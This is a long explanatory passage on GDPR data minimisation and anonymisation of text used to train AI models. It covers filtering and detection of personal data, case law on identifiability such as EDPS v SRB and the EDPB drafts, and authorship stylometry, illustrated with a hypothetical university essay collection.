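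However, developers are right that minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data. The EDPB states this in its draft on web scraping, and the Cologne court accepted that Meta needed a lot of data. Even when developers can justify a very large corpus as necessary, they still have to sort it.

### Sorting the text, step by step

The EDPB expects a developer to assess what data it needs before scraping starts, and to consider first whether synthetic data (artificially generated text) would do instead of real people's writing. If it would not, the developer should list the data it plans to collect and set precise collection criteria. A developer building a model to answer gardening questions, for example, might collect only pages about plants in English and French, instead of using untargeted scraping, in which a program follows every link it finds. The EDPB considers that narrower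 criteria may be crucial for showing necessity under legitimate interest.

The developer then excludes whole sites, including the social networks for minors and other sensitive sites that the EDPB wants scrapers to avoid. The EDPB also says that leaving out pages behind a login and online directories where anyone can look up a person's address can help with the balancing test. Excluding whole sites is crude, but it is the only step that doesn't require anyone to read the text.

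Many websites have a robots.txt file that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch. The EDPB says controllers should leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping through such a file or through a CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit only humans. It adds that the absence of a robots.txt file is not consent. The file is a weak safeguard for personal writing because the site's owner writes it, and a woman who posted about her divorce on a forum has no say in it.

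Category filters remove kinds of data that the purpose does not require. The EDPB gives bank transactions and location data as examples, provided the developer can separate them from the rest, for instance because they are stored in their own directories. This works well for databases but poorly for prose, where one sentence can mix categories. For example, "We live behind the church in Ballyvaughan, so the soil is thin" contains both location data and gardening advice.

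Removing duplicates reduces the amount of personal data in a corpus. A program can compute a short code from each document and delete any document whose code matches an earlier one. It can find near-copies by counting the short runs of words two documents share. A phone number in a forum signature may appear under 2,000 posts, and removing the repeats leaves one copy to find and mask. The EDPB also lists removing duplicates as a protection against memorisation, which repeated text makes more likely.

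Copies also make excluding sites less effective. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed sites that had opted out from a large collection of web pages, then searched the rest for runs of 50 words or word pieces that matched *New York Times* articles. The share of documents with a match fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished the articles. Similarly, a deleted forum post may still be quoted on other sites.

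The developer then looks for identifiers in the remaining text. The EDPB recommends filters that detect personal data by its format, such as phone and social security numbers, and pseudonymising or anonymising personal data where feasible. The developer can replace each identifier with a placeholder or an invented value. With invented values, "call Deirdre on 065 555 0142" becomes the same sentence with a different name and number. This keeps the text natural and makes it hard for a reader to tell a real name that the software missed from the invented ones. Neither method necessarily makes the text anonymous.

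Finally, the developer deletes the raw copies. Masking a corpus gives limited protection if the developer also keeps the unmasked version, as Digi's forgotten test database showed. But teams that want others to be able to check their work have a reason to keep the raw text. *Apertus 1.5* describes storing raw, processed and tokenised data separately so that every change is explicit and repeatable. A developer can partly meet both aims by publishing its filtering code and a list of sources instead of keeping the raw text indefinitely.

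The EDPB lists prompt deletion of unnecessary data among the measures that can tip the balancing test in a developer's favour. This is somewhat inconsistent with its own rule that such measures must go beyond the GDPR's requirements, because minimisation already forbids a controller from holding unnecessary data. Deletion that minimisation requires should not also count in the developer's favour in the balancing test.

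### How software finds names and numbers

The simplest detectors are text patterns called regular expressions. A pattern for email addresses matches letters, digits and dots, followed by an @ sign and a domain name. International bank account numbers (IBANs) also contain a built-in check. A program moves the first four characters to the end, turns the letters into numbers (A becomes 10, B becomes 11 and so on) and divides the result by 97. A valid number leaves a remainder of 1, so the program can reject most random strings of the same length.

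Names have no such format. To find them, developers train a model on texts in which people have marked the names. The model learns to estimate from the surrounding words how likely each word is to be part of a name. "Rose" gets a high score after "my aunt" and a low one after "prices". The software masks every word that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more names but also masks more harmless words.

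Recall and precision describe this trade-off. Recall is the share of real identifiers that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Recall matters more for privacy because a missed name stays in the corpus, while a wrongly masked word only makes the text slightly worse. Precision still matters because a tool that masks every capitalised word has excellent recall on names but badly damages the essays.

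| Source | Text | Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* | Maths tutoring transcripts | Presidio | 75% | 25% |
| *REDACT* | Multilingual test texts, highly sensitive details only | Presidio | 7% | |
| *REDACT* | Same | GPT-4.1 | 74% | |
| *REDACT* | Same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | |
| *Personal Information Parroting* | Email addresses in the Pile | Patterns and rules | | 77% |
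| *Personal Information Parroting* | Phone numbers in the Pile | Patterns and rules | | 22% |

Presidio is a free tool from Microsoft that combines patterns with a trained model for names. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested it on maths tutoring transcripts. It found about three quarters of the personal details, but three out of four of its detections were wrong, often because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. Several large language models found about as many details with far fewer false alarms.

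*REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, shows that an overall score can obscure very poor results on particular kinds of detail. Presidio found only 7% of the details that the test classes as highly sensitive, 2% of those that appeared only in part and 7% of those that the writer had disguised. Language models did far better, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still missed about a quarter of the highly sensitive details. Newer models may do better.

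*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) used patterns and rules to search the Pile, a large open training corpus, for email addresses and phone numbers. The software flagged 16.4 million email addresses and 1.28 million phone numbers. From a hand-checked sample of 1,750 detections, the researchers estimated that about 12.6 million of the email addresses were real, but only 278,000 of the phone numbers. Order numbers and serial numbers can look like phone numbers.

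Small specialised detectors are improving. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compared a new detector with models from NVIDIA, Fastino and OpenAI, and the new detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons. On the same examples with the benchmarks' original labels, it came first in only 9, so a detector's score depends partly on who decided what counts as personal. The university can also run small detectors on its own machines, whereas using an outside company's language model to find the names would mean sending that company the unmasked essays.

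### Court judgments as a test

The Text Anonymization Benchmark consists of European Court of Human Rights judgments in which human annotators marked the personal information. Its test portion has 127 cases, according to *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025). The annotators distinguished direct identifiers, such as names and passport numbers, from quasi-identifiers, such as age, nationality and profession, which can identify someone in combination. Including quasi-identifiers makes the task harder than finding names and numbers.

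*Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) counts 1,612 direct identifiers in the test portion and 19,197 quasi-identifiers, about twelve times as many. Masking only the direct identifiers improved an automated privacy score by 0.34 points, compared with 0.23 for masking only the quasi-identifiers. Names are therefore the sensible place to start. But the score is a model's rating of how sensitive a text seems, and it does not measure whether anyone could identify the applicant.

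*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) measures recall on this benchmark as the share of marked passages that no longer appear in the output. This figure can mislead because, by the counts above, software that masked every quasi-identifier but missed every direct identifier would score 92% and still leave the applicant's name in the judgment. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) also warns about the limits of recall and describes tests in which an intelligent adversary tries to identify the person.

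### What 95% recall leaves in 3,000 essays

Suppose each of the university's 3,000 essays contains two direct identifiers, such as the writer's name and a friend's name. A detector with 95% recall would find 5,700 of the 6,000 identifiers and miss 300. If it misses each one independently, the chance that an essay keeps at least one is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so about 290 essays would still name someone.

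Misses may also cluster in the same essays. If the detector often misses nicknames or names that were rare in its training data, some students may have two identifiers left in their essays while others have none. In the extreme case, the 300 missed identifiers would all be in 150 essays.

The university would get much worse results if Presidio had the same recall and precision on the essays as it had on the tutoring transcripts. It would miss about 1,500 identifiers, leaving at least one in about 44% of the essays if the misses were independent, and it would mask about 13,000 harmless words or numbers. Essays contain less mathematics than tutoring sessions and probably mention more relatives, so neither the recall nor the precision carries over directly.

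The university can estimate the detector's recall, the share of identifiers it finds, by having two people mark the identifiers in 200 essays and running the detector on the same essays. If they mark 400 identifiers and the detector finds 380 of them, its recall in the sample is 95%. With a sample of that size, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 97%, so between about 170 and 430 identifiers would remain in the full collection.

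It also has a list of its students' names, which no web scraper has. Searching each essay for its writer's name will find most mentions of the students' own names without a trained model, though the search must allow for nicknames and misspellings. It won't find the name of Anna's brother. No name detector will remove "my younger brother has had seizures since he was six", because it contains no direct identifier.

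The data the university may keep depends on the proposal. To train the tool, it needs the essays and the lecturers' comments, and perhaps the marks, but not names or student numbers. An outside provider that drafts comments on an essay needs that essay and the assignment, not an archive of 3,000 essays. The minimum for publication depends on the research. A study of how students cite sources might need only the paragraphs with citations, and not Anna's account of her family.

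### Apertus: what one developer removed

Few developers document their filtering in detail. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre did so for Apertus, a pair of models they released in September 2025. They trained the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages.

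*Apertus* (2025) describes an unusually strict treatment of opt-outs. In January 2025, the team tried to fetch the robots.txt files of the million English and the million non-English web domains that contributed the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, the team removed all its text from 2013 to 2024, including pages that other organisations had collected before the site objected. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. Where no file was available, the team kept the text.

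The amount of data removed depends heavily on the default for sites with no robots.txt file on record. For one large collection of images and text, *Apertus 1.5* reports that removing only the sites known to have opted out discards about 2% of the data. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt file the team had on record would have discarded about 96%.

The team did much less to mask identifiers. It used patterns to replace email addresses, IP addresses and IBANs with markers, but it did not mask names or phone numbers, and it exempted code and mathematical texts because of false positives. It also dropped the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages, which may remove abuse aimed at individuals but does not test whether text is personal. Compared with the EDPB's draft, which appeared ten months later, Apertus did well on opt-outs but much less well on identifiers.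 If Anna had published her essay on a blog that allowed crawlers, these patterns would have left her name and her brother's illness in the corpus.

Fan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Apertus, measured how honouring opt-outs affects a model's performance. They trained two small models, with 1.5 billion parameters each, on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, and excluded sites that had opted out from the data for one of them. Across ten standard tests, the model trained without those sites averaged 42.8%, compared with 42.5% for the model trained on all sites, so the exclusion made no noticeable difference. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave an average of 42.6%.

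Medicine was the exception. A model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens, then trained further with the blocked medical sites included, scored 63.0% on questions about biomedical research, compared with 61.4% without those sites. On a second test, which covers public health, the gap was 2.4 percentage points.

The experiment is good evidence that a model does not need every source. However, both small models trained on the same number of tokens, so the result shows that other text could replace the missing sites, not that less text would be enough. Larger models may also behave differently. Most importantly for personal writing, the opt-outs came largely from publishers, so filtering lowered the share of news articles in the corpus and raised the share of personal blogs. Honouring opt-outs can therefore make a corpus slightly more personal, and the experiment did not test how masking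 the names in those blogs would affect model performance.

### When nobody knows what is in the corpus

Data minimisation requires a controller to compare data with a purpose. A developer with trillions of tokens cannot read them, and even the EDPB concedes that it is hard to know what a scraped dataset contains. Critics can reasonably say that the law requires the impossible, and that developers will respond either by giving up or by claiming in their documents to know more than they do.

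One reply is that data minimisation does not require a developer to know every item in its corpus. The estimate of 12.6 million email addresses in the Pile came from a hand-checked sample, and a developer can use the same method to estimate how many phone numbers, medical stories or children's posts its corpus contains. It can then decide which categories it needs, test its filters and record the results. Auditors often use sampling to check large sets of accounts.

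Developers are also partly responsible for not knowing what their corpora contain. A program that follows every link collects more unexpected pages than one with narrow criteria. *Apertus 1.5* notes that opt-out filtering by domain is not technically possible for datasets that have lost the address of the original page, and reports a preference for text sources that keep it. A developer that buys or downloads a dataset without those addresses has chosen text whose origin it cannot check.

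The reply is convincing for anything that a detector or a human sampler can recognise and count, but weaker for rare details in ordinary words. A sample of a few thousand documents will probably miss the one forum thread in which a man's neighbours discuss his drinking. Pattern matching will not find it either, since the thread may contain neither a surname nor a number. The developer can keep the thread out only by deciding not to collect that forum, before it knows the thread exists.

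## Pseudonymous and anonymous text: the legal test

Suppose the university removes every name and student number from its 3,000 essays and gives each essay a random code. If it keeps a list that matches the codes to the students, the essays are pseudonymised data. Someone can still tie them to a person, but only with additional information that the university stores separately and protects. Anonymous data does not relate to an identified or identifiable person, so the GDPR does not apply to it. Anyone who holds anonymous text can keep it, sell it or train a model on it without a legal basis under the GDPR. The university therefore has a strong reason to call the coded essays anonymous, but removing the names is not enough to make them anonymous.

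### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a controller deciding whether a person is identifiable has to consider all the means that it or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, directly or indirectly. Cost, time and the available technology all affect whether a means is reasonably likely to be used.

The leading early case on this test is the CJEU's *Breyer*, decided in October 2016 under the 1995 directive. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected that websites run by German federal institutions logged their visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify a connection to the internet. His address was dynamic, meaning it could change each time he connected. The government could not tell from the address alone who had visited, but his internet provider could.

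The Court held that no single party has to hold all the information that identifies a person. The Society for Computers and Law's commentary, *Breyer*, quotes the limits the Court set: a person is not identifiable if the law prohibits the identification, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. But after a cyber attack, a website operator could use legal channels to find out who was behind an IP address, so IP addresses could be personal data for the operator. By the same reasoning, a post signed "rosehip72" can be personal data for a forum that knows only the writer's IP address.

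In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel* (2023), a case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court of Justice added that data that is impersonal in itself can become personal when a controller makes it available to someone who has the means to identify a person. The data is then personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the controller.

*OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a prose text, a press release in which the EU's anti-fraud office described a researcher without naming her. It mentioned her nationality, her father's occupation and the size of her grant. The Court concluded that readers could identify her by combining such details with information online.

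### Coded comments: *EDPS v SRB*

The CJEU's judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), which linked opinions to their authors, also deals with identifiability. The SRB had consulted Banco Popular's former shareholders and creditors in two phases. In the first, they registered with proof of their identity and former holdings. In the second, those who qualified received a personal link to an online form with seven questions and limited space for answers. Each comment had a random 33-digit code. The staff who read the comments had no access to the registration data or to the key linking it to the codes.

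2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments. Software identified 20,101 of these as identical, and the SRB assessed only the first copy of any duplicated comment. In June 2019 it gave Deloitte access, on a secure server, to 1,104 comments about Deloitte's valuation of the bank. Deloitte could see the codes but never had the key. The SRB used the codes so it could later prove it had considered every comment.

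Some of the commenters complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. In its oral pleading, the EDPS (2025) argued that the test is objective because the law sets no conditions on who must be able to identify the person. On that view, the comments were personal data whoever held them, because the SRB could identify the commenters. The SRB replied that only Deloitte's ability to identify them mattered.

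The CJEU did not fully accept either position. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which held the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not undo the SRB's protective measures and those measures actually prevented it from identifying the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking the comments against other information. The Court reasoned that the test of reasonably likely means would be pointless if pseudonymised data were personal for everyone merely because a key existed somewhere. It also observed that an organisation that cannot identify anyone cannot fulfil duties such as informing the people concerned.

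Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Between nuance and caution*, points out that the Court had not previously addressed the transfer of pseudonymised data in these terms. The Court did not decide whether the comments were anonymous for Deloitte. With free text, the main difficulty is cross-checking against other information. If a shareholder writes that he sold his pharmacy in Lugo to buy the shares, Deloitte could search for those details to try to identify him, even though the random code on his comment reveals nothing about him.

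The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. A controller must name the likely recipients when it collects the data, partly so that people can decide whether to provide it. The SRB could identify every commenter at that point, and whether Deloitte could identify them later was irrelevant. The Court set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back for a decision on a separate complaint about good administration.

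The same rule applies to the university. If it already plans to send coded copies of next year's essays to a research institute, it must tell the students when it collects the essays, even if the institute will never be able to identify anyone.

### The EDPB's draft guidelines

The EDPB's July 2026 draft on anonymisation builds on this judgment. In the EDPB's view, identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a given context in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. For example, many people on a street may be wearing black suits and many may be walking dogs, but if only one person is doing both, that combination can identify them. For data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in reality, but it need not be zero.

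A controller starts by asking for whom the data is meant to be anonymous. It then considers the "relevant entities", meaning anyone who could contribute to an identification. Depending on the case, these may include recipients, rogue employees, friends and neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals. Their abilities can combine. For example, a neighbour may know a revealing fact but have no access to the data, while a company has the data and can hire someone to analyse it. A processor cannot rely on its own ignorance, because the EDPB assesses the data from the perspective of the controller that the processor works for.

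The EDPB offers two ways to assess whether data is anonymous. Under the contextual approach, the controller examines what each relevant entity could realistically do to identify the person. This follows the legal test most closely, but a controller that overlooks an entity's abilities may wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous. Under the simplified approach, the controller ignores the differences between entities and considers whether anybody could identify the person. The controller may then treat some anonymous data as personal, but this is safer than treating personal data as anonymous.

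The simplified approach is not a separate legal standard, so a critic cannot use it to prove that a controller is breaking the law. A controller can also combine it with a contextual assessment. The university, for example, might apply the simplified test to every essay and assess in context only those that fail.

The draft would replace the Article 29 Working Party's Opinion 05/2014, which already used three similar criteria. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* notes that the first criterion, formerly "No Singling Out", is now "No Record Isolation". The new name helps distinguish a record's uniqueness from the ability to use it to single out a person. Under the 2014 opinion, individual records also generally remained personal data for everyone while the controller kept the originals. That cannot be a general rule after *EDPS v SRB*. Controllers that found a dataset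 anonymous under the old opinion do not have to repeat the assessment, though the EDPB recommends periodic checks.

### Three criteria, one essay

Data that meets all three criteria can count as anonymous. If it fails one, the controller must investigate further, and the data may still turn out to be anonymous. Anna's essay about her brother's epilepsy, with her name removed, shows how this works for prose.

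| Criterion | The data meets it if | Anna's essay | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | no unique combination of attributes relates to one person | Fails, because nobody else wrote the same text | Can anyone single her out by it? |
| No Linkage | nobody can match it to a record about the same person in another dataset | Fails if she has told the story elsewhere | Does the other text identify her? |
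| No Inference | nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from it | Fails if the details show where her family lives | Can a likely reader draw that inference? |

**No Record Isolation.** A record is all the data in a collection known to relate to the same individual. The more attributes a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique, and an essay has thousands of words in a particular order. Almost any prose longer than a sentence or two will therefore fail this test, unless people copy it. Shareholders who pasted the same standard paragraph into the SRB's form could not be told apart by that paragraph.

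A text can be unique and still be anonymous. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) describes an EDPB example in which a cinema asks its visitors thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but nothing connects a set to an identifiable person, so the data can still be anonymous. An essay on the French Revolution without personal remarks may also be anonymous. Anna's essay is much less likely to be, because anyone who knows her family could recognise the story.

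**No Linkage.** According to William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* (2026), this criterion concerns matches made "with certainty or high likelihood". In another of the EDPB's examples, which PPC Land also describes, a board-game shop removes direct identifiers from its purchase records, then checks whether someone could match them to a public website where customers list the games they own. Anna's blog could allow the same kind of match. If she posted two paragraphs of her essay there, a reader of the essay could find them by searching for one sentence.

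Small changes to the wording may not prevent a match. The EDPB warns that it is hard to judge when inaccuracies in data are large enough to prevent linkage. Software that compares writing style may also link texts that share no sentences.

If the blog carries Anna's name, linking the essay to it identifies her, so the essay is personal data for anyone reasonably likely to make that link. If she blogs under a nickname and reveals nothing else, the university has to treat the essay and the blog as one larger record and apply the three criteria again.

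**No Inference.** An inference is specific if it relates to a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, rely on the data in question, and go beyond what general knowledge or information about the population would show. Suppose Anna writes that a helicopter took her brother to hospital because the ferry was not running, and that she used to pass her uncle's pub on the way to the island's only school. A reader may be able to identify the island and then the family.

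Suppose a researcher finds that students who write about illness at home often submit their work late. A lecturer applies this finding to Ben, whose essay was never in the collection. The conclusion about Ben is personal data, but because that conclusion rests on a general pattern, it does not make the collection personal data.

The EDPB suggests telling these situations apart by comparing two versions of the released data. One is produced by anonymising the original collection, and the other by applying the same process to the collection without Anna's essay. If an inference about Anna works equally well from both versions, it does not come from her essay.

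The same comparison works for statistics about text, and even a table of counts can fail the test. Suppose the university publishes only the number of essays in each seminar that mention epilepsy. The count for Anna's seminar is 1 with her essay and 0 without it. A classmate who knows that only Anna wrote about an illness in the family can infer that the illness was epilepsy, but only from the count that includes her essay.

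Sometimes the presence of a person's text in the collection reveals something about them. If the university released only essays that had failed, anyone who recognised Anna's would learn that she had failed.

### Releasing the essays to one institute or to everyone

Suppose the university sends the coded essays to an independent institute that studies how students build arguments. The institute decides its own purposes, so the university assesses anonymity from the institute's perspective. The university has to consider the authorised researchers, people who might receive a file by mistake, hackers, and authorities with legal powers to demand the data.

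In a similar EDPB example, a research institute with strong security accepts that its table of patient data might leak, but considers it extremely unlikely that people who know the patients would then receive it. The institute therefore leaves those people out of the assessment. This reasoning helps with Anna's case, because her cousins and classmates are the people most likely to recognise her essay.

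It does not help against a web search, because a researcher who has never met Anna can type a sentence from her essay into a search engine. The university could prevent this by giving researchers access only on a system with no internet connection and no way to copy text out, although a researcher could still remember a revealing detail. Conventional essays could well then be anonymous for the institute, but they would remain personal data for the university as long as it can identify the writers. It would be safer to leave Anna's essay out.

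Publication removes most of these protections. Anyone can then read the essays, including Anna's cousins, a future employer and a company that collects information about people. The university would have to assume that some readers know the writers and that others can search every blog and forum. Deleting the list of codes and the original essays would not solve the problem, because under *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel*, text that readers can attribute to a person becomes personal data for the publisher too, even if the publisher can no longer identify anyone.

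### One identifiable author is enough

A dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If one essay identifies its author and the university keeps it with the other 2,999, the university has to treat the entire collection as containing personal data. A name detector with 95% recall would leave direct identifiers in roughly 290 of the essays, so it would not anonymise the collection. The test also covers the people whom the essays describe, and Anna's brother may be easier to recognise than she is.

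The university can avoid this result by separating the essays it has carefully checked from the rest. A group of 500 checked essays can be anonymous for a recipient even if the others are not. This is more practical for 3,000 essays than for a web-scale corpus, where nobody knows which texts to remove.

One correct guess does not always count as an identification. The EDPB gives the example of an attempt to infer employees' salaries that is right about one person, but nobody can tell which one. Similarly, a program might name an author for each of the 3,000 essays and be right about one. It has not identified that student if it gives no indication of which answer is correct, but it has if it marks that one answer as nearly certain.

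### Contracts, motives and the falling cost of a search

Universities often make researchers sign an agreement not to identify anyone. The EDPB does not treat such an agreement as the kind of legal prohibition the Court meant in *Breyer*, because the parties can change or ignore it. The agreement can only supplement technical measures, and its value depends on whether the university can check compliance and enforce it.

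A law against re-identification may not be enough to make text anonymous. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, but not where there is evidence of a concrete risk that someone will break it. Such evidence includes weak enforcement, gains that outweigh the penalties, poor security, or earlier breaches in comparable situations.

*Anonymisation After SRB*, in the newsletter digidata, argues that the EDPB undervalues the organisational safeguards researchers now work under, such as accreditation, logging, audits and contractual penalties. This criticism is fair where a university can see every search a researcher makes, but weak once the researcher has downloaded the file.

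The EDPB warns controllers against assuming that nobody would bother to find out who wrote a student essay, because a lack of motivation is hard to prove and can change. Identification can also happen by accident, for example if a researcher who grew up on Anna's island recognises the pub. The value of identifying a writer still matters if it would justify the effort. A newspaper might pay a great deal to identify an essay by a future minister, while few people would pay to know who wrote about bridge design.

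Effort is the factor that AI is changing most. The EDPB says most known re-identification techniques are already quick and run on ordinary computers. It expects AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks with many steps, such as searching many websites, to reduce the time and cost further. Agents may be especially useful for gathering scattered public information, which is the slow part of identifying an author from small details.

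Suppose a person needs two hours of searching per essay. The whole collection would take 6,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, which a court might well consider disproportionate. If an agent could do the same searches for €1 per essay, they would cost €3,000 in total, and the argument from disproportionate effort would no longer hold, even though the text itself would be no more revealing.

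Text that is anonymous today can therefore become personal data later, and the controller is then accountable for processing it. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment, but digidata objects that it does not explain how often to reassess or who is responsible once others have received the data. This gap matters most for publication, because the university could not recall copies of the essays even if it took them off its website in 2030.

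### Should anonymity depend on who holds the data?

Supporters of relative anonymity argue that the same file can pose very different risks depending on who holds it. If a coded table is meaningless to an institute, the institute could hardly answer a request from a particular student. Treating such a table as personal data for everyone would also give organisations less reason to protect the key properly. digidata welcomes the EDPB's approach on these grounds and considers the rule on processors a good safeguard against evasion.

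In *EDPS v SRB*, the EDPB and the EDPS had argued for a broader concept of personal data. The EDPB warned that a controller could otherwise remove data from the GDPR's protection by sending it to an outsider, who might publish it or transfer it abroad. EDRi's *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) adds that people in pseudonymised datasets often remain realistically identifiable, because organisations share the datasets and combine them with other data.

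The CJEU answered part of this objection. If the institute passes the essays to a third party, and it cannot be ruled out that the third party has reasonable means of identifying the writers, the essays are personal data for both the transfer and any later processing by the third party. "Cannot be ruled out" sounds stricter than "reasonably likely", and the Court did not explain how the two standards relate. Before sending essays to a new recipient, a cautious institute would check whether the recipient could identify the writers.

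The organisation that benefits from calling data anonymous usually makes the first assessment. If the institute wrongly treats Anna's essay as anonymous, she may never learn that it holds the essay, and if she does ask for a copy, it will see no reason to answer. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the university must at least tell her about a planned recipient when it collects the essay, so she knows whom to ask.

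The relative approach is sound in principle, but it helps less with prose than with coded tables. A hospital can often keep the key to a table from a recipient, whereas the text of an essay may itself contain some of the information needed to identify someone. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) describes the draft as stricter in several respects than the position many organisations have worked from, particularly on processors, legal prohibitions and contracts. Those organisations may also have to revisit existing transfers of text.

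### The attempt to change the definition

The Commission tried to write relative anonymity into the GDPR's definition of personal data. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes the wording, under which information would not be personal for an entity that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal for that entity "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person.

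The first part is close to *EDPS v SRB*, but the second goes further. Under it, an institute that could not identify Anna could pass her essay to a data broker able to identify her, and still maintain that it had never handled personal data. According to PPC Land, the EDPB and the EDPS objected in their joint opinion of February 2026 that the second part contradicted the Court's ruling. They were right on this point, because the Court had relied on the rule about later recipients to address fears of a loophole.

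The Council rejected the Commission's version in a text dated 20 February, according to SCL's *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (2026). Germany wanted to keep part of the idea and, in written comments on the Council's draft in March, suggested a recital stating that information is not personal for an entity that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person.

The governments then concentrated on pseudonymisation. An early compromise text from the Council of the EU included a recital under which pseudonymised data "may no longer constitute personal data for certain" entities. EDPB guidelines would help controllers show this, but they would remain responsible for the assessment. The April draft added Article 29a on pseudonymisation. EDRi welcomed the removal of the new definition but feared that the recital would encourage too broad a reading of relative anonymity, and wanted guidance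 to focus on reducing risk.

The position the governments approved in October keeps the existing definition and, White reports, adds an amendment on pseudonymisation standards. Its final wording may differ from the spring drafts, and Parliament could still try to revive the Commission's definition. For now, the university must apply the existing definition, under which a coded essay is personal data for anyone who can realistically find out who wrote it.

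## How authors are identified from style and content

After software removes every name from the 3,000 essays, a reader can still compare their style with signed texts, look up the facts they mention, or infer traits of a writer until only a few people fit. People and programs combine these methods, but each method relies on different information and fails for different reasons.

### Counting small words

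Stylometry traditionally starts with function words such as "the", "of", "but" and "since". They hold sentences together in texts on any subject, and writers rarely choose them consciously. A WNYC Studios interview with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of someone who writes "since" where others write "because". Punctuation, sentence length and range of vocabulary can also distinguish writers.

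In the early 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used counts of common words to settle who wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers, political essays from the 1780s. Alexander Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and James Madison hardly ever used it.

A simple method compares how far each text lies from the average. Suppose students use "however" twice per 1,000 words on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, and use 60 commas, with a standard deviation of 10. An unsigned essay has 4 uses of "however" and 75 commas, so it lies 2 and 1.5 standard deviations above average. Anna's signed essays have 3.8 and 72, or 1.8 and 1.2 above. Her classmate Ben's have 1.5 and 66, or 0.5 below and 0.6 above. The average gap from the unsigned essay is 0.25 standard deviations for Anna and 1.7 for Ben, so Anna is the better match. A real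 comparison would use hundreds of features.

Short texts are difficult because each word or other feature appears only a few times. In a 1,000-word essay, one extra "however" moves the result by a standard deviation. According to the survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), a model with several hundred hand-made features needs several thousand words to pick the right author from 50 candidates more than 90% of the time. Alonso-Fernandez, Belvisi and colleagues tested author identification on tweets of up to 140 characters in *Writer Identification Using Microblogging Texts for Social Media Forensics* (2020). With over 500 known tweets per author and a few dozen to identify, their program put the right author among its top five more than 80% of the time, even with several thousand authors. With only 10 to 20 known tweets per author, it could do little more than narrow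 the list of candidates.

All this assumes that people keep the same style when they write about different subjects. According to the review *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), this is only partly true, and the degree varies between authors and datasets. In 2013, J.K. Rowling's style was consistent enough for analysts to identify her as the likely author of a crime novel published under another name.

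Larger candidate lists make the task much harder. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested style matching on blog posts with as many as 100,000 candidate authors. Narayanan's summary of the work, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), puts the earlier limit at about 300 candidates. The program was right about 20% of the time, while a random guess would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. When it gave only high-confidence answers, more than 80% of them were right, and it still identified about 10% of the authors. Accuracy rose to 30–35% for authors with 40 to 50 known posts, about twice the average number.

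### Learned representations of style

Newer methods leave the choice of features to a neural network. Developers train it on many pairs of texts to produce similar lists of numbers for texts by the same author and different lists for texts by different authors. Each list is an embedding of style instead of meaning. It can capture habits that nobody thought to count, but it is harder to tell what it measures. If each blogger in the training data writes about a single hobby, the network can succeed by recognising topics, and it will then fail when a gardening blogger writes about tax.

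A language model can also represent a style without producing an embedding. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model on each of eight authors' books. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. The method also supported Ruth Plumly Thompson's authorship of the fifteenth *Oz* book, first published under L. Frank Baum's name. However, few people have written several books that could be used to train such a model.

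Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, combined measurements of style with a language model's assessment. Their agent looks for people who may have written a news article, measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of words that occur only once, and gives the model these measurements and a description of the style. The model then estimates how likely it is that the same person wrote the two texts being compared.

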